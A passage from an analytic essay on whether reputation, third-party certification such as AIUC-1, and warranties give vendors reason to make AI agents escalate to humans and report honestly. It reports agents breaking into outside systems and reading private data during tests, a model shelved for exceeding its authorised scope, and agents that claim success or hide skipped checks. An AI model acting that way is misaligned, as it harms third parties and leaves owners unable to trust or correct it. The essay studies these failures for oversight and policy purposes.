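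However, the condition concerns profit, and these firms' profits lie mostly in the future. The Israeli news site ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares, and Anthropic's at $567 million. Investors who value each company at more than a trillion dollars clearly expect profits later, so the firms have future profits to protect. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recent growth partly to "aggressive price cuts", and a price war reduces the margin that makes honesty worthwhile, so buyers lose some of their protection even as they benefit from lower prices.

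Anthropic's customer base also supports the case for reputation. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes before it first sells shares to the American public. Anthropic gets a large portion of its revenue from a small number of customers and distribution channels, and losing even one could hurt it. Its customers include SpaceX and Microsoft, and companies of that size have the resources to check what an agent did. Anthropic also emphasises safety to attract businesses, so a bad failure would damage the reputation it relies on to win them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also lists the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk. Such risk lists are weak evidence of what worries managers, since companies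 must disclose their risks and have every reason to name too many.

How much careful customers protect the rest depends on what they do with their findings. Suppose that everyone buys the same agent, and that customers who supply a tenth of the revenue audit it and would catch a cut in quality nine times in ten. If they would leave without publishing what they found, a vendor that cuts quality loses 9% of its premium income on average, and a premium of $2.22 is enough to keep it honest. If they would publish and everyone would then leave, 22 cents is enough. But a bank that catches its agent misreporting has little to gain from publishing.

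Researchers and journalists do have reasons to publish. Yang and colleagues, like Meiklejohn, did so without needing a vendor's cooperation.

Reputation may work even without proof of a particular failure. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) found that better firms end up with more customers even when people judge quality imperfectly after use, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. He also found that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality, which is encouraging for the AI industry, where fixed costs are very high.

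Reputation works only if customers are more satisfied with the better product. With escalation they may not be, because customers notice needless questions more easily than missing ones. Word of mouth could then lead customers to the agent that is worse at judging when to ask.

### From a failure to a lost customer

A failure harms a vendor only if somebody notices it, blames the vendor, and then leaves or warns others. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 50% and 50%, the detection probability is only 5%.

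Rare failures are hard to learn from. If an agent fails to ask a necessary question once in 50,000 tasks, and a firm gives it 1,000 tasks a month for six months before a new model replaces it, the firm has an 11% chance of suffering even one such failure. With an agent that fails twice as often, the chance is 21%. Most customers of either agent will see nothing wrong, and a customer that suffers one failure still can't tell which agent it has. A thousand such firms would together suffer about 120 failures with the better agent and 240 with the worse, but to see that difference they would have to recognise the failures and pool them.

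Blame is often open to dispute. When an agent deletes a customer table, the owner may say that the agent should have asked first, and the vendor may reply that the owner had given it permission to delete tables. Careless vendors escape blame if buyers accept such excuses, but careful vendors are blamed for their customers' mistakes if buyers ignore them. Either way, vendors have less reason to be careful. Suppose a careless vendor has a 5% chance each year of losing its reputation, and a careful one has a 2% chance of losing it unfairly. The premium needed to keep vendors careful then doubles, from $4 to $8, because carelessness adds only three percentage points to the risk and a careful vendor is less sure of keeping its future income.

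The formula also assumes that a vendor loses its whole premium when buyers catch it. Customers who find switching inconvenient may complain but stay. If exposure drives away only a tenth of the business, the required premium rises from $4 to $40.

Vendors replace models often, which raises a different difficulty, because a vendor can claim that its new model has fixed the old one's failing. Klein and Leffler describe what happens when everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale. The firm has no future sales to lose in the final period, so buyers won't pay a premium then. The firm therefore has no future premium to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

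Vendors eventually withdraw each model but usually stay in business, so a reputation can carry over to the next model if buyers attach it to the company's name. Relying on the name is reasonable for qualities that come from the company's habits, such as how thoroughly it tests, but riskier for the behaviour of a particular model, which may change with the next round of training. However, Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, extended Klein and Leffler's model and found that a firm could carry its reputation across products only if it had a monopoly on at least one of them. He was studying different products under one brand, so the result applies only loosely to successive versions of an agent.

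### When one vendor's failure hurts the others

Buyers may also fail to tell vendors apart. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a group's reputation as the sum of its members' reputations. Outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they judge the member partly by the group's past conduct. A member's reward for behaving well therefore depends on how others behave, and a group's history can leave it stuck with a stereotype.

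Anthropic tells investors that it faces this problem. In its filing, Ortutay reports, the company warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models caused no harm.

When vendors share the damage from a failure, each has less incentive to prevent it. Suppose five equal vendors split the loss from a failure that only one caused. That vendor bears a fifth of the loss, so the premium that keeps it honest rises from $4 to $20. The other four pay for a mistake they could not have prevented. They would all gain from raising the worst vendor's standards, but each would prefer the others to pay for it.

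The opposite can also happen. A customer who leaves one vendor still has work to do and may take it to a rival, which then profits from the scandal and has a stronger reason to be careful. The outcome depends on whether buyers blame the company or the technology for a failure. Buyers had little to help them decide in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar failures within weeks of each other.

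### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that agents it had been running in a cybersecurity test had probably carried it out. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that other OpenAI agents had probed American government websites.

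Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, and later added another case. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic told investors four models had hacked into other people's systems. One gained administrator access, changed system settings and read a person's private information.

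Both companies then reported strong sales. The April to June figures below are derived from Bloomberg's growth rates. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so their growth rates are more comparable than their totals.

| Vendor | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $7 billion | $10 billion | Nearly 50% |
| Anthropic | About $11.5 billion | About $17 billion | About 47% |

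Buyers may have cared about the incidents even though revenue rose, because revenue can rise while a firm's reputation is costing it money. If OpenAI would otherwise have grown by 60%, the incidents cost it well over half a billion dollars in three months, but its accounts would show only a strong quarter. Comparing the two companies doesn't reveal the loss either, because both had incidents and any damage to the whole industry would have affected both.

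Customers can also react in ways that don't show up in sales figures. A firm might keep its subscription but remove the agent's access to the payment system and put a person back in charge of refunds. Other firms may be waiting for their contracts to expire. Much of reputation's effect also comes from fear, so if vendors improved their testing because the incidents scared them, reputation had an effect even if no customer left.

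Anthropic's growth did slow sharply, from more than 140% in the previous quarter. Thezvi attributes this to models that people liked less than OpenAI's, concerns about one model's data retention, and possibly a seasonal dip. He does not list the break-ins as a cause. This is one commentator's judgement, but it shows how many other things affect revenue at the same time.

The autumn figures are just as hard to interpret. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent rate of sales scaled up to a year, was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) adds that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections. The shortfall could be delayed punishment,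 or the projections may have been too hopeful. Competition may also have contributed. Thezvi considered Anthropic's newest model clearly the best available that autumn, and ynet points to growing competition from cheap open models that companies can run themselves.

*OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was already approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Earlier press reports had put it near $70 billion, and Blake attributes the gap to a difference in method. Comparing the two figures directly would therefore wrongly suggest that the market had punished OpenAI with a collapse in revenue.

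Share prices should be more informative than revenue, because investors are buying future profits. Anthropic went public in November, weeks after describing its models' break-ins in its IPO filing, and ynet reports that it raised about $81 billion at a value of about $1.5 trillion. It had aimed for $1.4 trillion. Investors evidently did not expect the incidents to ruin the company, though they might have paid more without them. OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion after first seeking $30 billion. One investor blamed Anthropic's share sale, which had drawn on much the same pool of money.

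Even a clear commercial punishment would have shown only that buyers react to failures they know about. The theory also depends on buyers finding out, and the events of 2026 provide hardly any evidence of how often they do. These incidents had outside victims, and Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. When an agent fails to ask its owner a question, there is no third party to report the failure.

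### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales because of a weakness in a human-control feature, before any buyer could have discovered the weakness.

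A company protecting a valuable reputation would behave this way. After the summer's incidents, reporters and large customers were watching for agents that exceeded their authority, so the chance of exposure for this failing was unusually high. When d is close to 1, even a small premium is worth protecting. By the same reasoning, reputation is less likely to prevent failings that nobody is watching for, such as a report that doesn't mention a skipped check.

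Other motives would have led to the same decision. OpenAI may have feared lawsuits or new regulation, or its managers may have thought the model too dangerous to release, a motive that Klein and Leffler's assumptions rule out. There is also selection bias, because a shelved model can make the news, while a model that a vendor releases despite a worrying internal test looks to outsiders like any other launch.

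## The case for certification by outside auditors

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it acted on tests that no customer could have run. If it had released the model anyway, buyers would have had no way to learn the results. An outside auditor with access to the model and the company's records could have told buyers.

An accurate certificate turns a credence quality into a search quality, which buyers can check before they pay. A shopkeeper may use an agent for a year without finding out how well it escalates to a human. With a certificate, she can look this up in advance, although she still couldn't judge it herself.

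The certificate also has to be cheap. In the earlier lemons example, a sound agent is worth $100 and costs $85 to supply, while an unsound one is worth $60 and costs $50. If competition holds prices at cost, a buyer gains $15 from the sound agent and $10 from the unsound one. Certification can therefore add at most $5 to the sound agent's price before buyers switch to the unsound one. A vendor with 100,000 customers could spend up to $500,000 a year on audits, but one with 200 customers could spend only $1,000, which would pay for little auditing.

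The auditor's mistakes use up the same small margin. Suppose that half of all applicants are sound, every sound one passes, and the certificate is free. If the auditor also passes one in seven unsound agents, a certified agent is worth $95 on average. A buyer who pays $85 for it gains $10, the same as with the cheap agent. If the auditor passes a larger share of unsound agents, buyers do better to ignore the certificate.

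### Unraveling

In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* separately argued that sellers of good products will reveal their quality even if no law requires it. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose an auditor has scored every agent on the market for escalation, the scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and each agent is worth its score in dollars. Vendors choose whether to publish their scores. If none do, buyers pay the average, $50, so every vendor with a score above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then infer that the unpublished scores are between 0 and 50, and offer $25 for those agents. Vendors with scores above 25 now publish too, and the offer for the rest falls to $12.50. This continues until only the vendor with the lowest score hasn't published, and buyers assume that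 an unpublished score is 0.

The argument assumes that vendors can withhold their scores but can't lie about them, so somebody has to verify the scores or punish false ones, which is the auditor's job. If an audit costs $10 per customer, unraveling stops at a score of 20. Agents with unpublished scores sell for $10, and the vendor of an agent scoring 15 would keep only $5 after paying for the audit. If the audit costs more than $50, nobody publishes, because even a perfect score raises the price by only $50.

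Buyers must also know that a silent vendor has tested its agent and is withholding the score. Suppose that half of all vendors have never tested their agents and buyers can't tell which. Vendors with scores below about 41 can then stay silent and pass as untested, and buyers will offer about $41 for any agent without a disclosed score. A vendor that suspects its agent escalates badly therefore has a good reason not to test it.

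Buyers also have to notice when a seller leaves information out. Gabaix and Laibson's hotel guests never think about the price of parking, so they would not wonder why a hotel's website omits it. Similarly, a buyer who has never asked whether an agent reports its own failures won't notice that a certificate for this is missing.

Buyers could infer little from a missing certificate in 2026. The main standard for agents was about a year old, and a vendor without a certificate might have failed the audit or might have been waiting to see whether any customer asked for one. Lacking a certificate becomes more damaging as more rivals hold one, so a young standard needs some early adopters before unraveling can push other vendors to certify.

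### What only insiders can see

Cihon and colleagues argue that certification can address both credence and Potemkin attributes. An auditor can assess a credence attribute, such as protection against rare threats, by pooling more observations than any one customer has. To assess a Potemkin attribute, which only insiders can see, the auditor needs the vendor's own records.

Vendors are reluctant to open those records to the public. According to Tomei and colleagues, audits offer a middle course between secrecy and full disclosure, which could expose a company's technology. The auditor examines the confidential material and reports only the verdict to the public. This protects the vendor's technology, but buyers then have to trust the auditor instead of the vendor.

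Certification can fail in two ways, which Cihon and colleagues call decoupling. In symbol-substance decoupling, the auditor passes a product that doesn't meet the criteria or fails one that does. In means-ends decoupling, the product meets the criteria, but the criteria don't achieve their purpose. For example, a standard might require an approval prompt before every change to a database. An agent could comply perfectly, but users faced with 200 prompts a day might approve them all without reading them.

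The paper recommends keeping certificates accurate through repeated assessment by qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence rather than relying only on the applicant's documents. It also recommends that failure have negative consequences for the applicant. This is hard to arrange in a voluntary scheme, because a vendor that fails in private looks the same as one that never applied.

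Cihon and colleagues are fairly optimistic about what a well-designed certification scheme can do. They cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices and that companies with those practices had better environmental records. These findings are correlations, and the companies that applied may have been the ones that already cared about pollution.

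### How AIUC-1 works

The most developed certificate for AI agents is AIUC-1, which the venture-backed startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 requirements, called controls, in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover dangers that older certificates leave out, such as prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read.

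AIUC described the procedure in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, outside auditors assess a vendor's controls, and AIUC runs technical tests on the agent, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The audit is annual and the tests are quarterly. Schellman (2026), an American compliance firm that became the first authorised auditor in February, said the tests include thousands of adversarial scenarios, drawn from real incidents and designed to make the agent misbehave.

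More auditors have followed. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced full accreditation in November after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, whose agents handle customer service. Its auditors review the working product's code, configuration and logs, so they gather some evidence that the vendor did not write for them.

CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable hold certificates, and that KPMG obtained its certificate for the aIQ Capture platform after more than 900 technical tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. That is a lot of testing for a buyer to do, but very little for finding rare failures. If an agent misses a necessary question once in 50,000 ordinary tasks, a random sample of 900 has less than a 2% chance of including such a failure. Adversarial tests should do better because they concentrate on situations where failure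 is likely, but only if the testers have thought of the right situations.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, partnered with AIUC on a certification for AI assurance. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established report on how a service company controls its systems. Many corporate buyers already ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report, so the combination could introduce AIUC-1 to buyers who would never have looked for it.

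### The controls on escalation, approval and reporting

A certificate for agents could cover data leaks and prompt injection very well without covering whether the agent asks the user when it should, so the individual controls matter more here than the six domains.

| AIUC-1 control | What it covers | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| C007 | Flagging high-risk outputs for human review | Optional |
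| C009 | Ways for people to intervene | Optional |
| D003.4 | Human approval before sensitive actions | Supplemental |
| D004 | Outside tests of whether the agent misuses its tools or exceeds its scope | Mandatory, every three months |

The first three controls are the closest to human control in the ordinary sense, but a vendor can earn the certificate without them. AIUC's example for the Financial Stability Board is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The expected evidence includes a list of permitted tools, transaction limits and records of each action, but it includes human approval only "where selected as a supplemental control".

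The optional control C007 is also easier to satisfy than its name suggests. An April 2026 copy, myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, requires a document that defines high-risk outputs and a mechanism that detects them. Examples of acceptable evidence include a screenshot of a keyword list. The procedure for human review of flagged outputs is supplementary. An auditor following this text would learn that a flagging system exists, which a buyer might have seen in a demonstration, but little about whether it flags the right things. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety domain, which includes C007.

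The mandatory control, D004, is much more demanding. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, another April copy, requires qualified outsiders to test whether the agent executes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended scope. They must repeat the tests at least every quarter and record what the vendor did about the results. The tests cover the part of honest escalation that concerns authority, and they check the agent's behaviour directly.

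A test for unauthorised actions doesn't obviously cover cases where an agent should be in doubt. Suppose an owner has given an agent permission to delete old database tables, and the agent finds one that might still be in use. Deleting that table is within its authority, so the test would pass the agent, though a good agent would have asked first. Owners and vendors can argue over who was to blame for such failures, so these failures damage vendors' reputations the least, and a test of permissions is also likely to miss them.

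AIUC's controls cover faithful reporting indirectly. Those listed for transparency, performance and human oversight include labels for uncertain answers, outside tests for hallucinations, and logs of what an agent executed. None of these controls tests whether the agent's final report matches its log. A hallucination test might catch an agent that invents a completed task, but an agent can also mislead by not reporting that it skipped a check. A buyer or auditor who has the logs can still compare them with the report, as Yang and colleagues' detector does.

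AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board to treat models' summaries of their own reasoning as "unverified explanations" and not to rely on them. A control that compares an agent's work reports with its records would be a small extension of that advice, and it would probably cost little, since the logs already exist.

A buyer who reads only the publicity could easily think that the certificate covers more than it does. When Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents to auditing firms, announced its certificate in May, its technology chief said that its agents had traceability, human oversight and guardrails at their core. "That's what AIUC-1 certifies," he added. Fieldguide may well have chosen the optional controls, but its customers would have to ask to find out.

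Buyers would also have to ask what the auditors examined. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. He advises buyers to check which model versions are covered and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. This advice is sensible for a bank, but the shopkeeper who wanted to look something up before paying is unlikely to follow it, so the limited understanding of certificates in Zhang and colleagues' model seems realistic.

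### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, instead covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which the organisation builds or uses AI. Aprio (2026), an accounting firm that certifies companies against the standard, describes requirements for setting up, maintaining and continually improving such a system.

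A company could hold this certificate and still sell an agent that never asks a question. Its management system might be in good order if the company had assessed the risk, assigned someone to manage it and reviewed the decision on schedule. The certificate is more informative about Potemkin attributes, because an auditor can examine how a company decides what to test and who may overrule a bad result, which no amount of testing the finished agent would reveal.

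Management certificates also stay relevant for longer, because a company's habits change more slowly than its AI agents. An AIUC-1 result applies to a particular agent, and a new model can make it obsolete the day after a quarterly test. AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent after a change to its model, permissions or approval thresholds, but an agent that changes every few weeks would need constant reassessment. For much the same reason, Cihon and colleagues suggested in 2021 that AI certificates should emphasise governance criteria of lasting value and revise their technical criteria as the technology changes.

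The two schemes also differ in who accredits the auditors. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited Aprio after assessing its competence and impartiality against a separate international standard. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. As Zeltser notes, calling AIUC-1 a "standard" therefore rests on AIUC's own authority.

### Who pays the judge

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the AI agents that pass. Zeltser, who has written about compliance certificates for many years, considers this the most important fact about the scheme. He cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. A company that earns money from certificates has a reason to write criteria that its customers can meet. The closest precedent Zeltser gives is credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid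 the agencies that rated them. This arrangement, known as issuer-pays, contributed to inflated ratings.

Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the vendor chooses which one to hire. Zeltser sees the same problem in SOC 2, where auditors compete for repeat business and promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of the reports. The AICPA's involvement may bring professional discipline to AIUC-1, but the AICPA's own SOC 2 also lets vendors choose their auditors.

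Some of the roles overlap further. Under the agreement it announced, Schellman collects the audit evidence and also gives vendors guidance on becoming certified. Fieldguide holds a certificate and sells software that auditors use for AIUC-1 audits. These arrangements don't prove that any audit was lenient, but they give people who should be willing to fail a vendor commercial reasons to stay on good terms with it.

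AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC pays if a certified agent causes losses. This is a serious answer, and the rating agencies had no comparable incentive. But the strength of the incentive depends on how many certified vendors buy the insurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that certifying a bad agent earns AIUC $20,000 and adds $100,000 to the claims it can expect if the vendor is insured. AIUC would then expect to lose $80,000 by certifying the agent if every vendor is insured, but to make $10,000 if only one in ten is, because expected claims would fall to $10,000.

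The reply also applies only to failures that lead to an insurance claim. An agent that wipes a customer table will lead to one, but an agent that falsely says it tested something may never cost AIUC anything, because nobody finds out. AIUC therefore has the least incentive to check whether agents report their work faithfully, which is where buyers most need someone else to check.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and that certificates should inform an institution's judgement without replacing it. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence".

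### An honest certifier that reveals little

A certificate can be uninformative even when the certifier isn't corrupt. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that can measure quality perfectly and never lies, but has no competitors and chooses both its fee and how much to publish.

In the earlier example, agents have scores from 0 to 100. A certifier that publishes exact scores can charge each vendor at most what that vendor gains from publication. At a fee of $25, vendors with scores above 50 pay, and the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per vendor on the market, which is the most it can earn by publishing exact scores.

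If the certifier instead issues a plain certificate to every vendor that applies, buyers assume that any vendor without one has the worst agent on the market and offer nothing for that agent. Certified agents are worth $50 on average, so the certifier can charge almost $50. Every vendor pays, including the best, because its agent would otherwise sell for nothing. The certifier earns four times as much as before, and buyers know no more than they did without certificates.

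In Lizzeri's more general model, a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality meets some minimum. He also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, since a rival can attract the best vendors by publishing their scores. The model isn't specific to AI, and the extreme result requires buyers to assume the worst of uncertified products, which few buyers of agents did in 2026. It is more useful as a warning that if large companies came to require AIUC-1 from every vendor, AIUC could charge more for a simple pass and would have less reason to publish how often each agent failed to ask. ISO 42001 offers limited competition because it certifies something else.

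### Trust seals and pollution audits

Edelman tested an earlier generation of certificates in *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011). In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that charged the sites it certified. Edelman compared a list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that used bots to download programs from websites and check them for spyware, and to submit new email addresses and see how much junk mail arrived.

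By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other popular sites tested. A shopper who preferred sites with the seal would have roughly doubled the risk of choosing an untrustworthy one.

Edelman's explanation is that a seal is worth most to a site that people would otherwise distrust, while a famous retailer doesn't need one. Dubious sites therefore apply, and they pass unless the certifier checks carefully. The comparison was observational, so certified sites could have looked worse just because they did more business online and had more opportunities to misbehave. But the gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. Sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, however, were slightly safer than average, so a seal does not necessarily attract untrustworthy sites.

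An auditor that promises regular retests may not carry them out. In 2014 TRUSTe, which certified the privacy practices of websites, settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it claimed to conduct.

There is better evidence on whether a different arrangement would help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where the law required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but when independent teams measured again, they found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings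 fell just below the legal limit.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Researchers randomly placed about half of them in a new system that assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent teams repeated some of the measurements to check the work. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

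Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The more accurate audits led plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Certification of AI agents is likewise supposed to change what the audited firms do.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the fee or the repeat measurements. The law also required Gujarat's dirty plants to be audited, and a regulator could punish them for bad results, whereas a vendor that dislikes a strict AI auditor can find an easier one or go without an audit. AIUC already decides who may audit, and it could still copy some of the design by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a pool of vendors' fees and sending a second firm to repeat a sample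 of audits. AIUC watched one of Sensiba's audits before accrediting the firm, but that was a weaker check because Sensiba knew which audit AIUC would watch.

Repeat checks also need something that a second team can measure. If two firms give the same version of an agent the same 500 situations, they should get similar results. But two auditors who read the same policy on human review may disagree about whether it is adequate, and their disagreement would not show that either had audited badly. The Gujarat design therefore suits the tests of behaviour in D004 much better than the documents in C007.

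### Audits by law and by invitation

Legislators can influence both the demand for certificates and the conduct of auditors. Two California bills, as their sponsors proposed them in 2025, illustrate these approaches. SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The certifying bodies would have had to plan for risks that included cyberattacks, weapons and models acting autonomously. Autonomous action is closely related to human control, but the bill set no requirements for when an agent should ask or how truthfully it should report.

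A legal defence would give vendors a reason to seek certificates even if buyers ignored them. It would also make a lax certificate more valuable to a careless vendor, which would worsen the problem Edelman identified. The outcome would depend largely on how strictly the attorney general supervised the certifying bodies.

AB 1405 proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency before conducting certain AI audits, and that the public be able to report their misconduct. A public register that included complaints would let auditors build good or bad reputations over many clients, but it would not require them to test a product's escalation or reporting features.

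Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who work inside the company. Outside auditors rarely get this access. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can see Potemkin attributes directly: how many tests the company ran, which ones it dropped, and what it did when a result was bad, including whether it released the model anyway.

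Both commitments are voluntary, and neither certifies a particular product. A buyer choosing between two agents would benefit only if the evaluators examined escalation and reporting and were free to publish their findings about the company, even though it can ask them to leave.

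## The case for warranties and insurance

A vendor can also offer a warranty, such as a promise to pay the buyer $10,000 whenever its agent fails to ask a necessary question. The more often the agent fails this way, the more the promise costs, so a careless vendor would lose money by offering it. The warranty therefore gives buyers evidence that such failures are rare, as well as compensation when they happen.

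The unraveling argument comes from the first half of Grossman's 1981 paper. The second half deals with qualities that a seller cannot describe or prove at a reasonable cost. Buyers can't easily verify how well a factory built a car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. If badly built cars break down more often, a guarantee against breakdown can replace a guarantee of good construction. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss offers a similar guarantee, and clients can check the verdict more easily than her account of her past cases.

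Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent without careful escalation has a 5% chance each year of causing its owner a $10,000 loss. Careful escalation costs the vendor $150 per customer per year and cuts the chance to 1%. Under a warranty that covers the whole loss, a vendor with the feature expects to spend $250 per customer each year ($150 on the feature and $100 on claims), while a vendor without it expects to spend $500 on claims. The careful vendor can therefore offer the same warranty at a lower price. Buyers can choose the cheaper vendor without knowing anything about escalation, because either one would cover their losses.

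Grossman's main result is that rational buyers will take anything less than a full warranty as an attempt to mislead them, even if the seller is a monopolist they have never dealt with before. Suppose buyers would pay $2,000 a year for an agent with a full warranty, and a vendor offers its agent without a warranty for $1,850, assuring them that it rarely fails. The vendor gives up $150 in price, so it gains only if it avoids more than $150 in expected claims, which means that the chance of failure is above 1.5%. In that case, the buyer expects to lose more than the $150 discount and should turn the offer down. The same reasoning applies to any other discount the vendor would gain by offering.

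He contrasts this with an earlier model by Michael Spence, in which better firms offer larger warranties and buyers infer quality from a warranty's size. Spence's buyers have to know how warranties and quality are related across many sellers, which buyers of a new kind of product have had little chance to learn.

Grossman's result assumes that the buyer and seller can both see whether a failure happened, and that the buyer cannot affect how likely a failure is. Both assumptions fit AI agents badly.

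### Failures that buyers cannot prove

If buyers can prove only a quarter of failures, the careful vendor's expected claims fall from $100 to $25, and its total cost falls to $175. The careless vendor's cost falls from $500 to $125. This reverses the signal, because the careless vendor can now offer an identical warranty for $50 less. Its customers can expect $375 a year in uncompensated losses, compared with $75 for the careful vendor's customers, but buyers comparing the warranties see only the difference in price.

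| Share of failures that buyers can prove | Careful vendor's cost | Careless vendor's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $250 | $500 |
| 50% | $200 | $250 |
| 37.5% | $187.50 | $187.50 |
| 25% | $175 | $125 |
| 10% | $160 | $50 |

The break-even share is the cost of the feature divided by the expected loss it prevents, or $150 divided by $400. A cheaper feature, or one that prevents larger losses, therefore needs less proof.

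A vendor doesn't pay for a failure under warranty if the buyer never claims, just as it doesn't pay if nobody can prove the failure. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, studied warranties when some consumers do not seek redress. For example, if buyers could prove half of all failures but only half of those buyers claimed, the vendor would pay for a quarter of all failures.

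A larger payment could make up for the missing claims. If the vendor paid $40,000 for each proved failure when buyers could prove only a quarter of them, the two costs would return to $250 and $500. But a buyer with good evidence would then gain $30,000 from a failure and be strongly tempted to let one happen.

False claims make the warranty more expensive for honest customers. If 2% of customers each year win $10,000 for losses that the agent didn't cause, each vendor's annual costs rise by $200 per customer. The careful vendor keeps its advantage because the increase is the same for both.

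### Evidence that depends on the agent

Failures of human-control features are unusually hard to prove. To claim under a warranty for missed escalation, the owner must show that the agent had reason to doubt its instructions at the time, and the log doesn't record whether it did.

A false report can prevent a claim because the owner doesn't know anything has gone wrong. By the time the damage appears, the records may no longer exist, or other changes may have obscured the cause.

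A warranty can even save a vendor money if its agent reports fewer of its own failures. Suppose that two vendors each sell an agent with a 5% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. The first vendor's agent reports its failures, while the second's always reports success, so buyers can prove 80% of the first agent's failures and 20% of the second's. The first vendor expects to pay $400 per customer and the second $100. Even if honest reports let owners halve their losses, the first vendor would still expect to pay $200, twice as much as the second.

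This also makes it harder for a warranty to reward careful escalation. If the careful agent reports truthfully and buyers can prove all its failures, it costs its vendor $250. A careless agent with misleading reports costs its vendor less unless buyers can prove at least half of its failures. In the earlier comparison, that threshold was 37.5%.

Vendors could avoid much of this difficulty by tying payment to events that records can confirm. For example, a vendor might promise to pay if its agent sends more than $500 without a recorded approval. This would cover cases where the agent exceeds its authority, but not cases where it has authority but should have had doubts.

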